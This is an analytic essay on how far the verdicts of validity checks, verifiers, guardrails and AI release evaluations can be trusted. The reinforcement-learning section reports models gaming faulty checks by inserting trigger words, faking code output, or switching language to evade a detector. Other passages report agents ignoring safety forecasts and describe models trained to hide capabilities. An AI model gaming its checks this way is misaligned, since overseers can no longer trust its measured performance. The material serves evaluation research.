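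Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, nevertheless recommend the mean. They ran about 4.6 million combinations of methods, data sets and settings, and compared several summaries of each learning curve, including the first five scores, the last five and the last one alone. Agreement between these summaries ranged from close to almost none, but the mean of the whole curve correlated well with all of them. They also note that most gains come early and that methods often end at similar levels. These are good reasons to use the mean to find which method generally saves the most labeling. But a certifier needs to know how reliable one set of verdicts is after a known number of tests, which the mean doesn't show.

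Lämmle and colleagues report both the mean and the final value. They expect the mean to reflect overall performance and sample efficiency (how quickly a method learns from its measurements), and the final value to reflect "the end performance of the method". In their first set of benchmarks, their method had a mean F1 score of 76.5% and a final score of 92%. The weakest alternative, a classifier that tests the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, had a mean of 39.35% and a final score of 73.99%. The gap between the two methods is about 37 points in the mean but only 18 in the final score.

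The mean can also overstate a method's final result. On the Michalewicz benchmark with eight inputs, the standard verdict's recall averaged 98.2% over the campaign but ended at 97.1%, probably because a check that has seen few errors certifies almost everything, then loses some recall as it learns where the model fails. The cautious verdict's recall on the same benchmark averaged 51.3% and ended at 64.8%, so in that case the mean understated the final result.

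### What an F1 curve hides

On that benchmark, recall fell but precision rose from a mean of 88.5% to a final 89.7%. The F1 score calculated from these averages rises only from 93.1% to 93.3%, so on a plot of F1 the later tests would seem to have achieved almost nothing. But for every 1,000 valid inputs, the final verdicts include about 16 fewer wrong certifications and 11 more wrong rejections than the campaign averages. That is a clear improvement for anyone who considers a wrong certification even slightly worse than a wrong rejection.

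F1 can also rank the wrong method first. On Rosenbrock with eight inputs, random testing ended with a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 96.8%, compared with 94.5% and 92.1% for targeted testing. Random testing has the higher F1 score, 94.4% to 93.3%. But per 1,000 valid inputs, targeted testing makes about 28 fewer wrong certifications and 47 more wrong rejections. It is therefore the better method if a wrong certification is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Separate curves for precision and recall would show this difference and take up little more space than a single F1 curve.

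### Learning curves that cross

On the real nine-input data set mentioned earlier, Lämmle and colleagues found a crossing like the one between methods A and B. Random testing improved faster at first, but targeted testing ended ahead, so anyone who chose between them based on the first few batches would have picked the one with the worse final result.

The learning curves of different algorithms often cross when researchers compare them. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a study in which the curves of two algorithms crossed in 15 of 36 cases, with the simpler algorithm better on small samples and the more complex one better on large samples. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image classifier DenseNet121 did significantly better than MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples and significantly worse with 240.

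Crossings are a problem for anyone who drops weak candidates early to save effort. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, tests a procedure called successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, discards the worst performers and gives the rest more. The procedure almost always picked the best or the runner-up among five algorithms whose curves rarely crossed, but had much more difficulty with five whose curves often crossed. *Meta-Learning from Learning Curves for Budget-Limited Algorithm Selection* (2024) shows several data sets where the early leader usually stayed near the top, but notes that nobody can know in advance which data sets will be like this. It is therefore safer to compare validation methods at the budget the certifier plans to use.

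*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves a related theorem about repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. The better a strategy's guarantee on its losses during the trials, the worse the guarantee it can give on its final recommendation. A player who keeps losses low spends few trials on options that look bad, and so remains less sure that they are bad. The theorem doesn't apply directly to mean scores, because its losses come from the trials themselves, not from interim verdicts. But the trade-off resembles that of the plant-watering robot, which learns little about its model's faults if it avoids every doubtful move.

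### Averages over repeated runs

Lämmle and colleagues averaged their scores over 30 runs with different starting points. That is a fair way to compare methods, but a real certificate usually comes from a single run, which may go much worse than average.

The cautious verdict on Michalewicz with eight inputs had a final average precision of 94.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Individual results vary far more. If the standard error covers all 120 results (four models with 30 runs each), the standard deviation is 0.4 × √120, or about 4.4 points. A result one standard deviation below average would have a precision just under 90%, so about one certificate in ten would be wrong instead of one in 17. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 23 points for recall. Some of this spread comes from differences between the four models, and the published averages don't show how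 much comes from chance.

*Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) found that with fewer than ten restarts, lucky and unlucky draws of the same experiment gave drastically different results. It summarizes the runs by their median because outliers distort the mean. This makes rankings of methods more stable, but the outliers may be what a safety certifier most needs to know about. If nine campaigns in ten produce a precision of 99% and the tenth produces 60%, the median is 99% and the mean is about 95%. But a certifier who runs only one campaign has a one in ten chance that 40% of the certificates they issue will be wrong.

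It takes many runs to detect a small share of bad runs. By the rule of three, if none of 30 runs goes badly, the true share of bad runs could still be about 10%.

### Stopping when the score looks good

A final score is also misleading if the evaluators stopped because it was high. Suppose 80% of a check's certificates are right, and further work doesn't change this. After each of up to ten batches, the evaluators examine a new random sample of 100 certificates, and they stop as soon as at least 85 are right. Each sample has about a 13% chance of reaching 85 by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten does is about 75%. When a sample does reach 85, the score they report averages 86.4%, more than six points too high.

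Stopping at a target score is nonetheless an established practice in active learning, as *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues measured its effect in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (2013). They trained classifiers on news stories, with the aim of improving searches for evidence in lawsuits. After every 20 newly labeled stories, they estimated the classifier's F1 score and calculated how many fresh test stories would give it a 93% chance of passing a certification test. They stopped training once the training and test stories together fit within a budget of 10,000.

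Only 79.46% of the classifiers that got this far passed the test. The estimates fluctuated around the truth, and the first one to fit the budget was more likely to be too high than too low. When the researchers used hindsight to pick the moment with the lowest predicted cost, 27% of classifiers failed instead of the planned 7%. Waiting for many more estimates within budget brought the pass rate close to 93%, but longer waits also caused more runs to end without certifying a classifier.

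The bias in this experiment led to failed tests rather than wrong certificates because the last test was sound. Bagdouri and colleagues' remedy is to commit to a final classifier, fix the size of the test set, draw a fresh random sample and use it once. The test then stays valid whatever method the developer uses to decide when training is finished, even a biased one. However, the test uses up labels that could have improved the classifier.

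A fresh sample doesn't help if the evaluators keep drawing new ones until the classifier passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes lawyers' document searches that work this way. If the search fails the test on one sample, the reviewers add that sample to the training data, continue the search and later test it on a new one.

Evaluators who want to look at the results several times can use a method from clinical trials, adapted by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, that fixes the maximum number of looks beforehand and applies a stricter threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, an ordinary 5% test gives a false positive about 14% of the time. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at every look brings this back to 5%. On records from 206 models that process images and text, the adapted method could estimate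 scores to within 2.5 points at a fifth of the usual cost. If evaluators stop because a score is high, that score still tends to be an overestimate, so they should report the adjusted confidence interval with it.

Allowing a test to stop early doesn't have to weaken it if it runs to its planned end. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, prove that any valid test with a fixed number of observations can be converted into one that can stop at any time and gives the same result if all the observations are collected. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which applies such methods to language model leaderboards, also finds that this flexibility weakens the results only slightly when the data are analyzed at a point planned in advance.

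Another approach is to stop when the score is precise enough, whether it is good or bad. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried this in nine evaluations of language models. Stopping this way removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The rule isn't completely neutral, because the uncertainty around a success rate is smaller near 0% or 100%, so a lucky streak without failures can end testing early.

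Pilditch adds a safeguard for success rates below 1%. In that range, the rule treats the interval as five times wider than it is, in case a rare success has yet to appear. It has no such safeguard near 100%, so evaluators looking for rare dangerous responses should count those, rather than safe responses, as the "successes".

Lämmle and colleagues base their stopping rule on the estimated share of wrong verdicts. In their tests, this estimate tended to be slightly higher than the true share. They suggest requiring several consecutive estimates below the limit, so that a single estimate that is low by chance is less likely to end the campaign. But the rule counts wrong certifications and wrong rejections equally, so a campaign can stop while most of the remaining errors are wrong certifications, which are more dangerous.

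Reporting the best score from a test campaign has the same bias as stopping the campaign when the score is good. The certifier has to use the verdicts from the end of the campaign, but scores can fall after a peak, as *Multiple-criteria Based Active Learning with Fixed-size Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) reports for several methods.

### What to report

A report on a validity check should give readers enough detail to work out how far they can rely on its final verdicts:

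- The number of correct and wrong certifications and correct and wrong rejections at the end of the campaign, along with the tolerance and the number of test points. Readers can then calculate precision, recall and the expected cost for their own cost ratio.
- The stopping rule, when the evaluators chose it, and how many times they looked at the results. If testing ended early, the report should explain why.
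- Where the cases behind the final score came from, and whether anyone had already used them to train the check or to decide when to stop.
- Separate curves for precision and recall. A mean over the campaign is worth adding if testing might be cut short, provided the report states the budget it covers.
- For a method tested in repeated runs, the spread of the final scores and the results of the worst runs, as well as the average.

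## From a good test score to performance in use

A check can do worse in use than it did in testing, even if its score was measured properly on a fair sample. The test normally includes each model once and scores each verdict separately. In use, developers resubmit models that failed, designers search for whatever passes, and a verdict is only one step in a larger system.

### Trying again until something passes

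Suppose a check wrongly certifies 5% of invalid models. If repeated attempts are independent, the check rejects an invalid model 14 times in a row with probability 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 49%. A developer who keeps trying therefore has a 51% chance of getting an invalid model certified within 14 attempts, even though the wrong-certification rate is 5% per attempt.

Real attempts are seldom fully independent. If a check runs the same tests every time, an unchanged model will get the same result, but new random tests give it another chance to pass. A developer who learns which tests the model failed may need fewer than 14 attempts, because fixing only those failures can be enough to pass.

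Software can make thousands of attempts automatically. In a generate-and-test loop, a generator such as a language model proposes answers until a check accepts one. Let *b* be the share of the generator's answers that are right, *r* the check's recall and *w* its wrong-certification rate. On each attempt, the check accepts a right answer with probability *br* and a wrong one with probability *w*(1 − *b*). Call the sum of these *s*. The loop returns a right answer on attempt *k* with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*br*, since the check must first reject *k* − 1 answers. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

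P(right answer returned) = (*br*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

The last factor is the probability that the check accepts anything at all. Dividing by it leaves the precision of what the loop returns:

precision = *br*/*s* = *br* / (*br* + *w*(1 − *b*))

This is the formula for a single submission, with the generator's accuracy as the base rate. More attempts raise the chance of getting an answer, but not the chance that the answer is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same limit and extends it to several generators.

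The next table applies the formula to a generator that is right 20% of the time.

| Recall | Wrong-certification rate | Precision | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 45% | 2.5% | 82% | 9.1 |
| 45% | 0.5% | 96% | 10.6 |
| 45% | 5% | 69% | 7.7 |

Halving both rates leaves precision unchanged and doubles the number of attempts. A stricter check is therefore a good choice when it's easy to make more attempts and the check cuts wrong certifications by a larger factor than it cuts recall. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes this point about choosing among many candidate answers. But if the check rejects more right answers and lets just as many wrong ones through, precision falls, as the last row shows.

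Low recall also does harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar examined software agents that repair faults in real programs. Submitting an agent's only repair without a check fixed 32.5% of the faults. Submitting it only if a language model rated it at least 50% likely to be right fixed 25.1%, because the filter rejected good repairs and there were no others to submit.

### Imperfect tests of computer code

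The formula applies to one problem at a time. Over a mixture of problems, however, precision falls as attempts continue, because the easy problems drop out first. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) modeled this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using results from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on programming problems. In their model, 58% of problems are easy. The generator solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table follows from these figures.

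| Attempt | Problems with a right program accepted | Problems with a wrong program accepted | Precision at this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. If the harm is more than about five times the good, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

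Stroebl and colleagues also measured this on real code. They used the ordinary tests that came with two sets of programming problems as the check, and much more thorough tests to determine which programs were correct. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models with reported results. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made.

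These models are now old, but later work supports the main result. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the more attempts it took to find it. Suppose a check accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts at a problem pass, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if only one in 14 passes, about 68% are wrong.

Iyengar's results appear to conflict with the finding about weaker models because the two studies use different denominators. On one of the same problem sets, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and all correct programs pass, then at these pass rates 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong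 model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger fraction of them pass the tests.

A wrong-certification rate measured on one generation of models may therefore be too low for the next. Iyengar recommends measuring it again whenever the generator changes. For checks that give a score, adjusting the cutoff may be enough. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. When Iyengar reset the cutoff so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers.

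Repeating a check on the same answer helps only if the check's mistakes are at least partly independent. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The second increase is proportionally larger, so the vote slightly lowered overall precision. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same vote raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

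### The winner's curse

Designers who choose the best-scoring option also tend to choose the one whose score is most inflated. This is the winner's curse, and it occurs even when the check is right on average.

Suppose ten brake designs all stop a car in 40 m, and the limit is 38 m. A simulator has no overall bias, but its prediction for each design is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 m. Each design has a 16% chance of seeming to meet the limit, and the chance that at least one does is 82%. If engineers pick the design with the shortest predicted distance, that prediction averages 36.9 m, although the car still needs 40 m to stop. With 100 such designs, the shortest prediction averages 35.0 m, so a wider search makes the chosen design look better by increasing the error in its prediction.

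Choosing the design with the best score can still be sensible. If the designs' true stopping distances also vary with a standard deviation of 2 m, the best of ten scores about 4.4 m better than average in the test, and its expected advantage on the road is about half that, 2.2 m.

Searching is more dangerous when designs can score well because of a fault in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is right about 99% of designs but wrongly scores the other 1% above any sound design. It is 99% accurate on a random sample, but an engineer who tries 300 designs and takes the best has a 95% chance of choosing a wrongly scored one. The rope-pulling robot described earlier failed in a similar way when its planner chose routes that worked only in its simplified model of the rope.

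Such a search depends on the precision among the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the average over everything that passes. Iyengar proves this for systems that generate a fixed number of answers and return the one with the highest score, and finds both cases in practice. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from many checks gave 86–93% right answers on a set of mathematics problems, compared with roughly 81% using judges. On the science questions it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% using a single judge.

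### When the check trains the model

Training can search for a check's mistakes far more thoroughly than an engineer can. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models, the model writes several answers to each problem, a check grades them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer the check accepted.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in an otherwise perfect check of arithmetic answers. With the perfect check, two small models improved from about 20% right to about 90%. When the check also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python" instead, their accuracy fell to nearly zero because they learned to write pretend code and made up its output.

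The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models toward consistent over- or underestimates. In both versions, the wrong-certification rate rose to nearly 100% during training, so a low rate measured before training doesn't show how often the check will pass wrong answers later.

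Random errors are much less harmful because a model cannot learn to exploit them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, with random errors, training improves accuracy as long as the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of programs during training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average final score was within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, though the loss at 20% could be nearly three points given the uncertainty. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The experiments provide little evidence about the persistent blind spots that Egashira and colleagues studied.

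Wrong rejections also harm training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, reviewed about 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were right. (This is a share of rejections, not of all answers, as the paper's abstract says.) The checker often failed to recognize right answers written in a different format or in words. This wastes training problems, because the method learns from differences between answers to the same problem and learns nothing if the checker rejects them all. Early in training, the checker rejected every answer to 50% of the problems, but a more careful review found no right answer for only 35%. Adding a small language model to reconsider rejections sped up training and raised the final pass rates by up to 10%.

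Egashira and colleagues found that models often learn to avoid wrong rejections. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. A check that rejects every answer on some topic is worse, because the model can't avoid the rejections and so can't learn that topic from the check.

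### From a detector's errors to a car that stops

Even without repetition or search, one component's error rate may be a poor guide to how the whole system performs. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how to calculate the system's performance from the component's error rates. In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. It must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk beside the next cell, and must not stop otherwise.

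At each step, a detector labels the sidewalk as containing a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and the controller treats that label as the truth. If the label is "nothing", the car speeds up by one unit, unless it is already at its maximum speed. If it is "object", the car slows down by one unit until it reaches a speed of 1. If it is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan for stopping at cell 56. The calculation has three steps:

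1. Take the probability of each label from the detector's confusion matrix, a table showing how often it gives each label to each kind of scene.
2. For every position and speed, work out where each label would take the car next. This gives the probability of every possible move.
3. Use standard software to add up the probabilities of all the routes on which the car does what it should.

The paper's first detector labels a pedestrian as "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, as "object" twice and as nothing three times. If the car starts at a speed of 10, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" makes it brake, so the chance of braking at each step is 12/15. The last label has to be "pedestrian". Although the detector has a recall of 67% on each look, the car therefore stops for the pedestrian with a probability of only (12/15)<sup>9</sup>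 × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, but the correct value is 0.0895.)

This calculation shows why some detector errors matter more than others. The car still slows for most of the approach if the detector mistakes a pedestrian for an object, but it speeds up if the detector mistakes the pedestrian for an empty sidewalk. Both errors are misses, so they lower recall by the same amount.

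Badithela and colleagues then varied precision and recall, with "pedestrian" as the positive class and a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also for an object or an empty sidewalk. Cars that started slowly recovered from errors more easily, because they could correct a wrong label before gaining much speed. The researchers concluded that maximizing either measure alone could not meet all the requirements.

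The 9% figure also depends on the controller and on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent, neither of which affects the detector's precision or recall. If the detector either recognized a particular pedestrian at every step or missed them every time, the same car would stop 67% of the time. A controller that committed to stopping after a single "pedestrian" label would stop almost every time over ten independent looks. But this detector also reports a pedestrian on 3 out of 15 looks at an empty sidewalk, so over ten independent looks that controller would stop for an empty sidewalk about 89% of the time.

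### Guardrails that predict danger

A more recent example concerns language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as handling files or operating a simulated household robot. A predictive guardrail uses a language model to forecast an action's consequences so that the agent can avoid dangerous actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast as advice, and agents that had to revise any action the guardrail blocked.

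The table shows results for four agents. Rule-following and completion are scores out of 100 on office-style tasks. The last column gives the share of household tasks each agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Rule-following: none / advice / blocking | Completion: none / advice / blocking | Safe household success: none / advice / blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
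| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

Blocking improved rule-following for all four agents on the office tasks. On the household tasks, it raised safe success for one agent and lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as much text processing on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

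One reason was that some forecasting models had poor recall for dangerous actions, even though they were accurate overall. Several models' recall also fell sharply when they had to predict more than one action ahead.

The agents also made poor use of the forecasts they received. On the office tasks, they changed their next action after 88–95% of the forecasts they asked for, but their recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions was at most 20%. In one case, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

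To test whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, while the guardrail still blocked actions based on its original risk judgments. Rule-following rose by 3.5 points, and completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky, rule-following reached 90.1 but completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score alone would rank the reversed guardrail above the working one. The household measure, safe success, is therefore more informative.

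Better forecasts might not be enough either. The researchers also tested each of the Qwen agent's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result instead of a forecast. Its rule-following score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. Knowing that one action is safe doesn't prevent the agent from making a mistake later in the task.

### Narrowing the gap

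A fresh test after the search has ended removes most of the winner's curse if its errors are independent of the first test's. In the brake example, an unbiased track test with the same 2 m spread would pass the chosen design only 16% of the time, so the chance that a bad design gets through would fall from 82% to about 13%. Running the same simulator again would not help if it made the same error about that design.

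Generated tests can supply new cases with little effort, but someone has to check them. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined driving tests from generative simulators, which can produce impossible scenes, near-duplicates or conditions different from those the tester asked for. Of the 360 tests they requested in their main experiment, 304 ran in full and 56 only in part. They counted a test as evidence only after ruling out duplicates and failures caused by the simulator.

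If an accurate check takes too many resources to use every time, occasional use may still help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with a perfect one at one training step in ten. This largely repaired the training runs that had stopped improving early, but not the one that had collapsed, which needed the perfect check at every second step. In most cases the models learned to give right answers but kept the behavior that fooled the faulty check, so that check remained useless for measuring them.

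Limiting resubmission involves a trade-off, because a second attempt also allows valid models that were wrongly rejected to pass. The next table assumes that a check certifies 95% of valid models and 5% of invalid ones on each independent attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Valid models certified | Invalid models certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 14.3% |
| 14 | nearly 100% | 51% |

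The second attempt certifies another 4.75% of the valid models and another 4.75% of the invalid ones. If half the models are valid, it is worth allowing only if a wrong certification is no worse than a wrong rejection. The third attempt certifies almost no more valid models but another 4.5% of the invalid ones, so it is worth allowing only if a wrong rejection is at least 19 times as bad as a wrong certification. To allow 14 attempts and keep the overall wrong-certification rate at 5%, a certifier has to reduce the rate per attempt to about 0.37%, which will normally lower recall somewhat. Certifiers should also count attempts by product, so that a developer can't start again by renaming the model.

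The most direct evidence comes from outcomes in use. Certifiers can investigate a random sample of certified models in depth instead of waiting for complaints, since users may not notice a model's errors. If all 60 certificates in a sample prove sound, certifiers can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of certificates are wrong. They should measure the outcome people care about, such as whether a car stopped for a pedestrian and kept going when there was none. Where a single failure could kill someone, they need to collect this evidence on a test track or under close supervision first.

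## Release decisions for general-purpose AI models

A company that wants to release a general-purpose AI model can't test everything that millions of people might do with it, so it has to infer how dangerous the model is from a limited set of tests. The company usually certifies a negative claim, either that the model lacks some dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or that its safeguards are good enough to stop people from using that capability.

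A wrong certification here means releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and a wrong rejection means withholding or restricting a harmless one. As a middle option, companies can release the model with stricter safeguards. This usually sacrifices far less than withholding it, and developers have chosen it several times when they couldn't tell whether the danger was real.

### Why finding nothing proves little

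If a model completes a dangerous task once, testers know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. The value of a failure as evidence depends on how often the tests would have revealed the capability if the model had it. Tests that would reveal it 90% of the time have a wrong-certification rate of 10%. If the tests also never report a capability that isn't there, the base-rate formula gives these chances that a model still has the capability after a clean result:

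| Probability before testing | Tests would find it 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A developer who starts with a 30% probability that a model has the capability needs tests that would catch nearly 98% of capable models to bring the remaining probability down to 1%. To show that tests are this good, testers need models known to have the capability. They can create them by training models to hide something, then see whether colleagues find it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) seems to use evidence of this kind. In that report, experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" supports only the claim that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

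Users also have more time than testers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release tests. If drawing out a capability takes a skilled person a month, ten days of testing will probably miss it.

Failures are most informative on easy tasks. A model that can't do a simple part of a dangerous task can't do the whole task either. When better models pass the simple parts, the developer loses its best argument for safety but has no proof of danger. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with Claude Mythos 5. It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities, but the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR couldn't set a limit from these tests. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects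 lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model make mistakes such as choosing the wrong measures of success to focus on. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Tests of safeguards can become uninformative in the same way. OpenAI notes in its documentation for ChatGPT agent that recent models do almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, so the test no longer gives a useful signal.

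### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Anthropic's safety policy assigns models to levels of protection. The second level, ASL-2, includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third, ASL-3, adds defenses against sophisticated criminals and other attackers who don't work for a state. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed it. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one.

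This rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, as an equivalence test puts it on the claim of equivalence. It didn't place every model under stricter safeguards, since Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer terminal and connect to a user's other applications. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which the company defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precaution. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same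 reason.

The cost rule shows why such decisions can make sense. Suppose leaving a dangerous model without strict safeguards is 50 times as bad as putting them on a harmless one. The developer should then apply them whenever the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. Only four of the nine results in the table are below that threshold. If the only alternative were to withhold the model, and withholding a harmless model were 20 times as bad as putting safeguards on it, withholding would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above about 29%.

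The drawbacks of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 seem to have been small enough for this reasoning to apply. Anthropic used classifiers to block a narrow class of weapons-related material, reported a moderate increase in computing costs, and accepted that the classifiers would sometimes affect legitimate requests. It could also remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

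AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that OpenAI's agent performed much like earlier models such as o3. If that's right, the agent's new rating came more from OpenAI's caution than from a large gain in ability, and the earlier models may have deserved the same rating.

A strict rating helps only if the safeguards work and stay on. Anthropic expected people to find new ways around its filters. It also disclosed in August 2026 that it had turned off its bioweapon filters for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing how well the filters worked would not have revealed that they were off.

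### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with automated research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. On November 10, 2026, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

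Anthropic's declaration that the threshold was met goes further than the decisions of 2025, when the companies said only that they couldn't rule out a danger. The two November statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Using a forecast makes sense when measurements arrive late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, and Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can hardly check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

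The verdict also has milder consequences than it might once have had. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy contained a commitment to pause. The company replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Under the current one, it plans to record critical development work, watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and publish its findings. A company can more easily admit to meeting a threshold when the admission doesn't stop its work, so milder consequences may produce more honest verdicts, but they also make each verdict less protective.

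### Errors in the checks

METR's reviews of November 2026 show how a borderline result can look like a clear one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic said a speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

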